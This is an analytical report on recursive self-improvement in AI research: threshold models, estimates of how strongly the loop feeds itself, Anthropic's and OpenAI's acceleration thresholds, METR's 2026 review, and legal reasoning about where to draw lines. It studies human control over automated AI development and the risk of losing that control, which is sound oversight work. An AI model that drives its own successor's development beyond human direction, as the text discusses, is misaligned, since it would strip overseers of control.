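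The model makes strong assumptions. It reduces research capability to one number and puts a ceiling on what any one research approach can achieve. Near the ceiling, progress becomes so hard that R falls below 1 again, although a scientific breakthrough could raise the ceiling and restart the process. A laboratory could thus cross the boundary several times in both directions. Nobody has directly estimated the recursive gain or how fast research gets harder. Burtsev chose values to produce different kinds of behaviour and does not offer the dates as forecasts.

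Even if the model is right, its boundary doesn't correspond to any fixed share of AI labour. A laboratory with many people may have a high χ because it tests and uses AI's contributions efficiently, while a more automated one may have a low χ because much of its output fails evaluation. A rule requiring people to do at least a tenth of the work could therefore permit the first laboratory and forbid the second, even though the first has the stronger loop.

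Two laboratories may also cross the boundary together when neither would cross it alone. Suppose two similar laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.3 from the other's, through published papers or staff who change jobs. Together they reach 1.1. A regulator who checked each laboratory separately, and counted only what it did with its own discoveries, would pass both.

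### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), a group of economists and AI researchers, independently reached a closely related condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They measure progress in algorithms by how much computing power a laboratory needs to train a model to a given level. Progress speeds up by itself if algorithms that are 1% better lead to more than 1% more new progress per year.

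To estimate this, they multiply the strengths of three links, and the product has to exceed 1. The first is how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, which they set at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. The second is how much AI capability rises when algorithms improve. They put this at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. The third is how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable. It must then exceed 1/6.5, so each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%.

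Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9%. In a survey, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and Claude had gained 16 points on the index since early 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Spread evenly, a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, so the loop is a little over half as strong as it would need to be. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But 9% is an average, and they see signs that the return has risen recently. They don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

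The result also depends on how fast algorithms improve, which is disputed. Cunningham and colleagues assume a threefold improvement each year, but the estimates they list run from 1.5-fold to tenfold, partly because they cover different stages of training and different sizes of model. For example, using 2.5-fold, one estimate for the largest models, and leaving everything else unchanged raises the requirement to about 18% a point. Using tenfold raises the first link to about 2.1 and lowers the requirement to about 7% a point, which the estimated 9% already exceeds. Faster growth in research effort would raise the requirement again, and that growth has probably sped up since laboratories began running coding agents on a large scale. The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical, and calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger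 to sustain itself. Competent people can therefore place the industry anywhere from slightly past the boundary to far short of it.

Passing this boundary is also different from automating all research. Cunningham and colleagues show that full automation need not lead to the intelligence explosion that Irving John Good predicted, because discoveries may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, or one part of the work may slow the rest. Suppose a model's training needs two processes and AI can improve only one of them. However efficient that one becomes, the other still requires the same resources as before, and the apparent explosion ends as a "growth spurt". Their example has the same mathematical form as the partial-automation formula.

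In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also expect such frictions to end any extreme growth eventually, but say the point at which they would take hold is unknown.

### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball looks for the boundary in who runs the research. In November 2026, Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, distinguished weak from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for further railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor autonomously. Ball thinks no technology has done this, and that humans haven't either, since parents don't design better brains for their children.

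This is close to how Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement". Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) quotes the company's definition, an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The definition, like the red line that scientists drew in Beijing in 2024, concerns what a system could do, whereas Ball looks at what is happening.

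To apply the distinction, Ball asks who specifies the work. METR measured how well Anthropic's models do on well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that human researchers very often specified those tasks, within aims that managers had set. So he sees plenty of evidence of weak recursion and almost none of strong recursion. He would support laws that keep people in practical control of AI development, but he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI. Such a ban would outlaw a long-standing practice, and companies also rely on AI for safety research and for monitoring other AI systems.

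Many cases lie between the two. Salvaggio describes an experiment in which AI agents received research questions from papers submitted to a conference but not yet published. The agents had to design experiments, run them and evaluate the results, and the papers' authors graded the work. The agents managed the engineering, but they did not learn from feedback or recognise when an approach had failed and they should start again. Ball's definition of strong recursion requires both planning and execution. These agents, working on questions that people had supplied, did much of the execution but little successful planning.

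invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, gives another example. AI companies train their models in simulated workplaces. One might contain the documents and spreadsheets for a company takeover, together with criteria for judging whether the model has done the job well. People used to build these simulations by hand, and AI agents now speed up the work. An agent that writes such criteria helps decide what the next model will learn, although people still choose the subject. invertedpassion concludes that a crude form of recursive improvement is already under way and will simply become more sophisticated.

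Ball's distinction can have borderline cases like these and still separate the clear ones. But his two categories leave a rule-maker with much of the original problem, because planning can pass to AI gradually. A model might first suggest three experiments for a person to choose from, then recommend one, then run it unless someone objects. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette that people might even ask each new AI to refine the definition of "better". That would seem a real change in who is in charge, but a company could also hand over this job a little at a time.

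One could also ask how long a laboratory's research would keep producing better models if all the staff went home. The research would stop immediately at a laboratory that uses only code completion and continue indefinitely under full strong recursion. Most laboratories would fall somewhere in between, at hours or weeks. This measure would be useful to an inspector, but it is another continuous scale with no natural boundary.

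Ball's boundary and the one in Burtsev's model also separate different risks. Ball accepts that weak recursion could bring faster progress than anyone has yet seen, and with it more dangerous systems. He proposes to address this with outside evaluators, incident disclosure and audits. In Burtsev's terms, a laboratory whose staff set every goal could still have a reproduction number above 1. A system that designed its successors with no human help might improve them only slowly. A ban on strong recursion would therefore mainly protect human control and might do little to slow progress.

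### What researchers think of red lines

AI researchers disagree about whether assistance and self-improvement have a natural boundary. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. Ten of the 25 were recruited through personal contacts or recommendations, so the sample was not random, and only one researcher devised the categories for the answers. The proportion of interviewees who gave each answer is therefore weak evidence about the whole field, and the reasons they gave are more useful.

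Seventeen participants described a gradual path on which AI improves at coding and slowly takes over more of the research. But one researcher at a leading company expected a "bootstrapping level", where a model has the abilities it needs, such as ranking its own answers, so human time no longer holds research back. Another company researcher rejected the idea that self-improvement is absent today and will one day suddenly work.

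Twenty of the 25 participants counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Participants still disagreed about red lines, which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Some doubted that anyone could verify compliance. Others worried that a line set too early could block useful work and one set too late would do nothing. One participant expected that AI might reach a near-term threshold without much happening, making the threshold look silly in hindsight. Field and colleagues report that almost all participants favoured measures to increase transparency, such as mandatory reporting. Only five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, though often unprompted.

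A forecasting researcher at a nonprofit raised the objection most relevant to the continuum problem: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. Events since the interviews offer some support. A limit of 80% on the share of code that AI writes would have been easy to state, and Anthropic would have crossed it by May 2026. Yet Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the company's progress was not yet self-sustaining at that point. A limit of 1 on Burtsev's reproduction number would track the danger much more closely, but nobody can measure that number yet.

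The remark describes a tendency, and better data could weaken it. A concrete line is also easier to trust than a vaguer one. One former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because anyone can see how a crude rule works. More sophisticated supervision might fit the danger better, but outsiders would have to trust the supervisor's judgement.

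### Using a boundary nobody can see in advance

Suppose Burtsev is right and an exact boundary exists. A regulator studying one laboratory might think that, with everything else held constant, the boundary lies between 60 and 90 tasks out of 100. If she considers every number in that range equally likely, a limit of 60 carries no risk of crossing the boundary, a limit of 75 carries an even chance, and each additional task between them adds about three percentage points of risk. For her, a sharp boundary in an unknown place produces the same smooth trade-off as a scale with no boundary, and she still can't give a reason to prefer a limit of 66 to one of 67.

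She does have a better reason to set a limit at all, and to set it near the bottom of the range. If each task added the same amount of danger, going five tasks too far would do about as much harm as stopping five tasks too soon would prevent. If growth becomes self-reinforcing, going too far may do much more harm, and she may be unable to reverse it.

She can also narrow the range, because this boundary depends on facts about research, unlike the sharp cutoffs that Timothy Williamson attributes to vague words, which no inquiry could locate. The companies hold much of the evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. These figures would help her more than the share of code that AI writes, though they would describe only models that already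 exist.

If R rises slowly past 1, a regulator could learn of the crossing a year afterwards and might still have time to act, because the lead grows very slowly when R is just above 1. But one unusually capable new model could raise the recursive gain sharply and take a laboratory from well below 1 to well above it within a single generation. A regulator who plans to wait for evidence of the crossing is assuming that this won't happen.

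## How Anthropic's doubling threshold worked as the company approached it

A regulator who waits for evidence of a crossing needs to know what evidence would count. Anthropic tried to define this for itself in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The policy treats a doubling in the pace of AI progress as a threshold for stronger precautions. In 2026 the company came close to this threshold. It said several times that it had not reached it, then said on November 10 that it had.

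### What counts as a crossing

The version of the policy in force from March 2025 had two thresholds for AI research. A model would reach the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The higher one was a doubling of the rate of progress. AI for Less Suffering, a website that quotes Anthropic's policy updates, gives the old wording: "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

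Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of the policy on February 24. The entry-level threshold is absent from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as it stood in version 3.4, which took effect on July 8. What remains is one threshold for automated research, and the company can reach it in either of two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or there could be a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. An acceleration counts as dramatic under two conditions:

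- Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. It compares this with the rate it would otherwise expect, and also with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI.
- It must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable" to the automation of research or engineering, as opposed to extra staff, computing power or general productivity, so that progress will probably accelerate further if the trend continues.

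Progress in AI compounds, so doubling the rate means squaring a year's gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold in a baseline year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In the policy, Anthropic distinguishes this from making researchers twice as productive, because doubling their productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. Anthropic had clarified this in April because the old wording could have meant either.

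According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, reaching the threshold commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects. It does not by itself oblige the company to slow down. The goals include ambitious research on security, complete logs of all critical development work, and systematic tests of how Claude behaves. Anthropic would also publish progress reports for at least one outside expert to review. In the policy, Anthropic calls the roadmap's goals "not hard commitments". It recommends much stronger measures for the whole industry, such as security that could resist state-backed thieves and controls that bind even a company's chief executive. It says it can't commit to those measures on its own, because less careful competitors would then set the pace of AI development.

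### Verdicts before November

The threshold became a practical question in April, when Anthropic described a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The model scored above the earlier trend on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes some unpublished benchmarks, so the company had to say whether AI had caused the jump. Anthropic attributed it to people. According to its explanation, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Mythos #3*, the staff responsible had confirmed in interviews that they made the advances "without significant aid from the AI models available at the time". Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, and also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive.

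*Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of the company's case, lists other reasons. Early claims that AI had made large research contributions did not hold up when Anthropic looked into them. The company considered the fourfold productivity gain reported by staff to be well below what doubling progress would require. And a model's score on the index reflects the research that went into building it, not the research it will later do. That is a fair reason not to attribute Mythos Preview's score to the model itself, but it also means that a threshold based on observed progress will tend to be triggered about a generation late. Only the word "expect" in the policy, which allows for forecasts, can correct for that delay.

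Mythos Preview might already have reached the old lower threshold. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a survey of 18 Anthropic researchers. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four gave it even odds of qualifying after three months of work on the software around it. Nobody had thought this possible for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Anthropic suspected that the numbers would fall if it discussed the answers further. The 2025 policy would have required it to determine whether the model qualified, but the new policy didn't.

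In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. The company had argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Claude models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. It found later evidence, including its own tests of the model, more persuasive. METR also said the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating all of it, which is what the doubling test is meant to detect.

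By July the company was addressing acceleration directly, but not in the policy's words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the report on abilities and risks released with the model on July 24, gives two reasons for finding the threshold unmet. The model was not close to replacing the company's researchers, and Anthropic did not observe "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its progress. The policy also counts a doubling that the company only expects, does not require the doubling to be sustained, and requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of it, not all of it. The phrase may have been shorthand, but each of these changes made the threshold harder to reach.

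### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From mid-August to late October, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. METR published the result on November 5, and thezvi reprints long passages of it. METR's researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient the company's algorithms had become, figures on staff and computing power, and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff, but these did not cover the most sensitive topics.

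METR estimated the acceleration by comparing how fast Anthropic's models gained points on the company's index before and after October 2025. The models gained points 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. This range is wider than the confidence interval, presumably because METR also had to allow for the index being an imperfect guide to capability.

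The estimate depended on models the public had not seen. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. thezvi notes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that Mythos was a single leap and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. So even if the doubling test was clearly worded, an outsider could not have applied it reliably.

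METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration, although other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Staff said that most of the benefit came from AI assisting people, and METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. It found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that assessment, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as new information arrived.

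Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These figures come from informal polls and interviews, and there are good reasons to discount them. Respondents to a METR survey (2026) typically reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

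Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing on his own behalf, tried to avoid relying on self-reports. He started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with the calculation.

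Even the twelvefold figure would be compatible with progress that has only doubled. As an illustration, suppose that research productivity feeds into progress according to

acceleration of progress = (productivity gain)^0.3

with computing power and everything else unchanged. A fourfold gain then speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.5, and a twelvefold gain by about 2.1. Nobody has established that the exponent is 0.3. But if Anthropic's argument in April was that a fourfold gain fell well short, the same argument is much weaker once staff report a gain three times as large.

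Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the company's heavy redactions to the report in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to accelerate too. METR could still compare what Anthropic knew with what it had published. It found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

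### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. It warned in one amendment to its prospectus that it might soon reach the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says the warning concerned future models. Anthropic was still evaluating its data and had not found that any current model exceeded the threshold. It also said it did not currently expect that it could safely use Claude to design new frontier models on its own without meaningful human oversight.

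Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). In the system card, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.88 (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28) and concluded that the model did not cross the threshold. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that 32 of the company's 100 repeated fits of the trend came out at 2 or more, so Anthropic could not rule out a doubling. He also points out that METR had tested an early version of the model that was better at AI research than the released one. He finds it plausible that Anthropic weakened the model to stay below 2, but offers no direct evidence.

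The next day Anthropic amended its prospectus again, saying it had determined that the threshold was met. The company explained that it had reached this conclusion from its general pace of progress and its forecasts for future models, not from the behaviour of current ones.

The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because the card concerned one model and the prospectus concerned the company. But the policy's acceleration test is about the company's rate of progress, and it has always included expectations. Anyone who applied the test on November 9 to the facts Anthropic disclosed the next day would have had to conclude that the company met it. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already said, after the November 5 report, that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold.

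### How the wording and the baseline move the verdict

Much of the disagreement is over which figure to compare with the threshold of 2. Suppose AI caused 80% of the acceleration METR measured. The measured pace was 1.9 times the baseline, an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the baseline, which is below the threshold. If AI caused 55%, still a majority, it alone would have raised the pace to about 1.5 times the baseline.

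| What is compared with 2 | Low end of METR's interval | Best estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total acceleration | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| AI's part, if it is 80% | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| AI's part, if it is 55% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Total, against a baseline half as fast | 3.0 | 3.8 | 5.6 |

The policy as written requires a total acceleration of 2× and a plausible case that AI contributed substantially. The phrase "AI-attributable 2× acceleration" can be read as requiring other causes to be subtracted first. On that reading, if AI accounts for 80% of the gain, the total must reach 2.25× before AI's part is 2×. The subtraction also assumes that the causes add up. If a new training method pays off only because agents can run hundreds of experiments with it, there is no correct way to divide the gain between the method and the agents.

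Requiring an acceleration to be sustained can delay a finding for a long time. For example, an index that normally rises 15 points a year might rise 30 in one year because of a much larger model, then 15 the next. Progress doubled in the first year, but over the two years it was only 1.5 times the normal rate. If growth had instead stayed at 30 points a year, the first year's figures would have looked the same. Anthropic initially treated Mythos as a one-time jump. In the Mythos 5.2 card, it concluded that a lasting increase in slope fitted the scores better, a conclusion it could reach only because later models had kept up the pace.

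The last row of the table shows the effect of the baseline. Epoch AI found strong evidence on three of four measures that AI progress had sped up since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. These models improved two to three times as fast as other models. A baseline from before they existed would therefore be much slower than METR's, and the industry might have doubled that older rate for reasons that had little to do with automated research. Anthropic's current wording avoids this problem by using the fastest extended progress the company has seen without much help from AI. But someone has to decide when that help became significant. METR's baseline runs to October 2025, and staff were already using coding agents by then. If those agents sped up progress in the later part of the baseline period, AI would have accelerated progress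 more than a comparison with that baseline suggests.

### Acting before the estimate reaches two

A company with an estimate of 1.88 and an interval that includes 2 may already have crossed the line. If the true figure is exactly 2 and the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, a company that waits for an estimate of 2 will miss the crossing half the time.

The remedy is to act at a lower number. If the errors follow a bell curve, an estimate falls more than about 1.6 standard errors below the true value only 5% of the time. (The standard error is the typical size of the measurement error.) To keep the chance of missing a true crossing near 5%, a company should therefore act when

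estimate ≥ danger point − 1.6 × standard error

A 95% interval is about 3.9 standard errors wide. The interval in the Mythos 5.2 card is 0.66 wide, so the standard error is about 0.17 and the company should act at roughly 1.7. METR's interval is 1.3 wide, so the standard error is 0.33 and the company should act between 1.4 and 1.5. These figures are illustrative, because both intervals extend further above the estimate than below it, which a proper calculation would allow for.

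Anthropic's estimate of 1.88 was high enough to warrant action on either figure. With METR's wider interval, an earlier estimate was high enough too. According to thezvi, the card for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out about six weeks before METR's report, put the acceleration at 1.5 or more.

This margin causes false alarms. With a standard error of 0.17, a company whose true acceleration is 1.5 would reach the action point about one time in ten. With the larger error, a company at only 1.3 would reach it about one time in three. The margin therefore gives a company a reason to measure well and let outsiders check the result, because a smaller error lets it go further before the duties begin. Without a margin, a company has no such reason and may even benefit from uncertainty if it can treat "we can't be sure" as "no".

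The margin doesn't cover errors that push all the estimates in the same direction, as happens if the index leaves out abilities that matter. Delay needs a separate allowance. If the acceleration figure rises by 0.1 a month and a company takes two months to measure it and decide, the action point should be another 0.2 lower. Anthropic may also have chosen 2 as the threshold hoping to leave some room before the real danger point, in which case the number already includes part of the margin.

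### OpenAI's higher line

OpenAI set its comparable threshold higher. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. A model reaches that level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is the improvement from o1 to o3, which would take about four weeks at that pace.

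A line set at five times the earlier speed would be crossed much later than one set at twice that speed. If confirmation took three months, OpenAI would produce about three new generations of models, at the pace it describes, before anyone could declare the line crossed. The superhuman scientist is meant to give earlier warning, but the framework has no score or test that would identify one, so OpenAI would have to decide what "superhuman" means when a candidate appears. Its leadership makes the final decision on the advice of an internal group, so the company is as much its own judge as Anthropic is.

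Reaching OpenAI's Critical level has more demanding consequences, though, because OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's line is nearer than OpenAI's, but crossing it has mild consequences. A company that writes its own rules has an obvious reason to avoid setting a near line with severe consequences.

### Whether the threshold did its job

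One can read the events of 2026 as proof that a threshold fails when the company that set it also judges whether it has been met. Anthropic applied a narrower test in July than the one in its policy, published a risk report that understated the acceleration, and found the threshold unmet one day before declaring it met. The company also had a lot at stake. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi argues that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals without it.

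Defenders of the threshold can answer that it produced a public admission before anything drastic had happened. People were still directing the research at Anthropic, and METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could automate all of it. The threshold also gave outsiders something to hold the company to. McCandlish's summary was that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much", and without a stated threshold the public might have learned no more than that. Because the threshold was a number, METR, thezvi and Anthropic could argue over whether a specific figure was above or below 2.

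The fixed baseline also helped. In judging other risks, Anthropic often argues from the small difference between a new model and the last one, and thezvi worries that it will dismiss each difference in turn until the original argument no longer holds. A doubling measured from a fixed period doesn't allow this sorites-style reasoning, because small steps accumulate in the total.

The second reading seems right about the threshold as an alarm. But securities law may have done more than the voluntary policy to prompt the admission, which came in a prospectus, because companies can be sued for misleading investors in one. METR's access also mattered, and Anthropic granted it by choice.

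The threshold remains untested as a limit, because crossing it did not require Anthropic to stop or slow anything. Admitting a crossing was therefore fairly easy. If a crossing had meant a pause just before a share sale, the company would have been far more tempted to rely on an estimate of 1.88. A binding threshold would need a judge outside the company with access to the data that Anthropic redacted.

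The policy suggests adding thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure and carry lighter duties. A threshold of 1.5 that required Anthropic to publish its estimate and open its data to an outside evaluator would have applied by September, based on the figure in the Opus 5.5 card. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's analysis of its pace and of where it stands against the policy.

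## Why law enforces lines that could have been drawn elsewhere

Anthropic chose a doubling as its threshold without having to convince anyone that 2 was better than 1.9 or 2.1. If a legislature put such a number into a binding law, a company would probably challenge it in court as arbitrary. Judges have heard that complaint about many other laws and seldom accept it merely because the line could have been drawn slightly elsewhere.

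The best-known statement of the reason for enforcing such lines is Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's dissent in the US Supreme Court case *Louisville Gas Electric Company v. Coleman* (1928). Kentucky taxed the recording of mortgages but exempted loans due within five years. The majority struck the tax down because it thought the length of a loan had nothing to do with the privilege of having a mortgage recorded. Holmes argued that once the law distinguishes between extremes such as night and day or childhood and maturity, someone has to fix the point where one gives way to the other. That point looks arbitrary on its own, since a neighbouring one would have served nearly as well, but a point is necessary, and neither mathematics nor logic can locate it exactly. He concluded that judges should accept the legislature's choice unless it falls far outside anything reasonable.

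American courts later moved towards Holmes. In *Mathews v. Diaz* (1976) the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required some foreign residents to live in the country for five years before they could join part of Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. The judges accepted that people with almost equally strong claims would fall on opposite sides of the line. They also gave Congress more leeway because the case concerned immigration.

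Holmes's argument is partly about who should decide. A judge defers to an elected legislature, which answers to voters for where it puts the line. A company that sets its own threshold or a group of scientists that proposes a red line has no such claim to deference, so outsiders may fairly ask Anthropic why it chose 2 and OpenAI why it chose 5.

### Two senses of "arbitrary"

Holmes's argument bears on one of the four claims in the continuum objection, the step from "arbitrary" to "unjustified". That step seems convincing only because "arbitrary" has two senses. An arbitrary line can be groundless, meaning there is no good reason to draw a line there or anywhere nearby, or interchangeable, meaning there is no reason to prefer that exact point to its neighbour.

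Britain lowered the age of majority from 21 to 18 in 1970. Nobody matures overnight on their eighteenth birthday, so 18 and a month would work equally well. But the age has to fall within a reasonable range, because an eight-year-old can't judge a loan agreement and a 30-year-old shouldn't need a parent's signature. That range also depends on what the line is for. Americans can vote at 18 but can't buy alcohol until 21, and a person can defend both ages without claiming that people become adults at two different times.

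One way to tell the senses apart is to imagine moving the line a long way. Raising a town's speed limit from 30 miles an hour to 31 would do no harm that anyone could identify, but raising it to 60 would clearly make the roads more dangerous. A rule that let people drive only if their registration number was below 5,000 would fail this test as a safety measure, because moving the cutoff to 8,000 would make the roads busier but wouldn't let in worse drivers.

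The Kentucky majority thought the legislature had used the wrong scale, not that it should have chosen six years over five. A line on the wrong scale is groundless wherever it is drawn. This is the more serious risk for a law on AI research assistance. If a legislature capped the share of code that AI may write at 80%, a company could mount a much better challenge by showing that code share is a poor measure of the danger than by asking why the cap isn't 81%, which would fail. The better challenge would need evidence about how research works, and the fact that code share rises in small steps is irrelevant to it.

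A limit that could have been set elsewhere can still seem unfair to a company penalized for its 51st task when the limit is 50. The unfairness is smaller because the company knew the limit beforehand and could have stopped earlier, whereas a person who misses a benefit by a day usually had no such choice. Legislators can also make the penalty small just past the limit and larger further beyond it, and prosecutors can decline trivial cases. The 51st task is still not much worse than the 50th, but the company has much less reason to complain if it chose to operate close to the limit.

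### What rules and standards cost

A legislature could avoid exact lines by telling companies to keep "meaningful human control" of their research and letting a court decide later whether they had. That would be a standard rather than a rule. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas an adjudicator decides what a standard requires afterwards. For example, "no more than 30 miles an hour" is a rule and "no driving at an unreasonable speed" is a standard.

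Rules usually cost more to write, because someone has to study the activity and settle the details in advance. Standards usually cost more to apply, because everyone who wants to obey has to work out what a court will think, and the court has to investigate each case from the beginning. A rule is therefore a better investment the more often people use it. In a simplified form, a rule is cheaper over its lifetime when the number of cases exceeds

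break-even number = (cost of writing the rule − cost of writing the standard) / (cost per case under the standard − cost per case under the rule)

The cost per case should include the harm from wrong decisions. If a rule's mistakes are harmful enough to make the denominator zero or negative, no number of cases will make the rule cheaper.

In a hypothetical example from AI research, a rule costs $20 million to write and $0.1 million to apply to each case, while a standard costs $2 million to write and $1 million to apply. The rule costs $18 million more to write but saves $0.9 million per case, so it breaks even after 20 cases. If six companies each bring five cases a year, that takes eight months. But if research methods change so fast that the rule must be rewritten every six months, each version covers only 15 cases, and the standard is cheaper. If the rule's mistakes also do $0.5 million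 more harm per case than the standard's, the rule breaks even only after 45 cases and would have to last 18 months.

By this reasoning, the small number of regulated firms and the fast pace of change both favour a standard. Two features of AI research favour a rule instead. First, the relevant number is how often someone has to apply the law, and each company has hundreds or thousands of researchers deciding every day what to hand to an agent. Kaplow points out that people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily find out what it requires. An engineer about to start an overnight run can check a numerical limit but can't get a legal opinion on "meaningful". Second, a standard whose meaning is settled only after the event is of little use if the event is an irreversible loss of control.

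Case-by-case approval in advance avoids the second problem. A regulator applies a standard to a company's plan before the company may proceed. This would be too slow for motorists, but it's feasible for half a dozen firms that each start a few large projects a year. It requires officials who understand the plans. Companies also know far more than officials about what a restriction would cost them, so they may exaggerate the cost.

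A simple rule catches some harmless cases and misses some harmful ones, which is why people often say that rules err more than standards. A limit of 50 automated tasks, for example, would stop a laboratory from automating its 51st chart but permit another laboratory that had automated only its choice of research direction. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 2012) separates the question of how detailed a law is from the question of whether its content is set before or after people act. Lawmakers can write a detailed rule that weights each type of task differently, and a court can apply a standard crudely. More detail reduces errors, but it makes the law harder to learn and creates more boundaries to argue about.

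### Obeying a rule where it does no good

A company caught by such an error will say, perhaps correctly, that its own case is harmless and that enforcing the rule against it serves no purpose. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explains in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) why it should sometimes have to obey anyway. Suppose a restaurant owner puts up a "No dogs allowed" sign after customers complain about a noisy dog. The sign keeps out quiet dogs that would bother nobody, and it does nothing about noisy people. If a waiter admits every dog he expects to behave, he is following the owner's purpose, and the sign makes no difference to what he does. A rule has an effect of its own only if people sometimes follow it when doing so doesn't serve its purpose.

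Schauer accepts that this produces some worse decisions. In return, other people can predict what will happen, and nobody has to argue each case from scratch. Rules also take decisions away from people whose judgement the rule-maker has reason to distrust. This last advantage matters most for AI. A laboratory that wants to hand one more task to AI may believe that the task is safe, but it also stands to gain from believing so. If the limit stopped applying whenever the laboratory found it pointless, the laboratory would in effect be setting its own limit.

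Schauer leaves room to override a rule when the case against following it is strong enough. An AI law could provide for that by letting companies apply for exemptions, for example to automate research on detecting dangerous behaviour in models. The regulator would then decide what counts as an exception.

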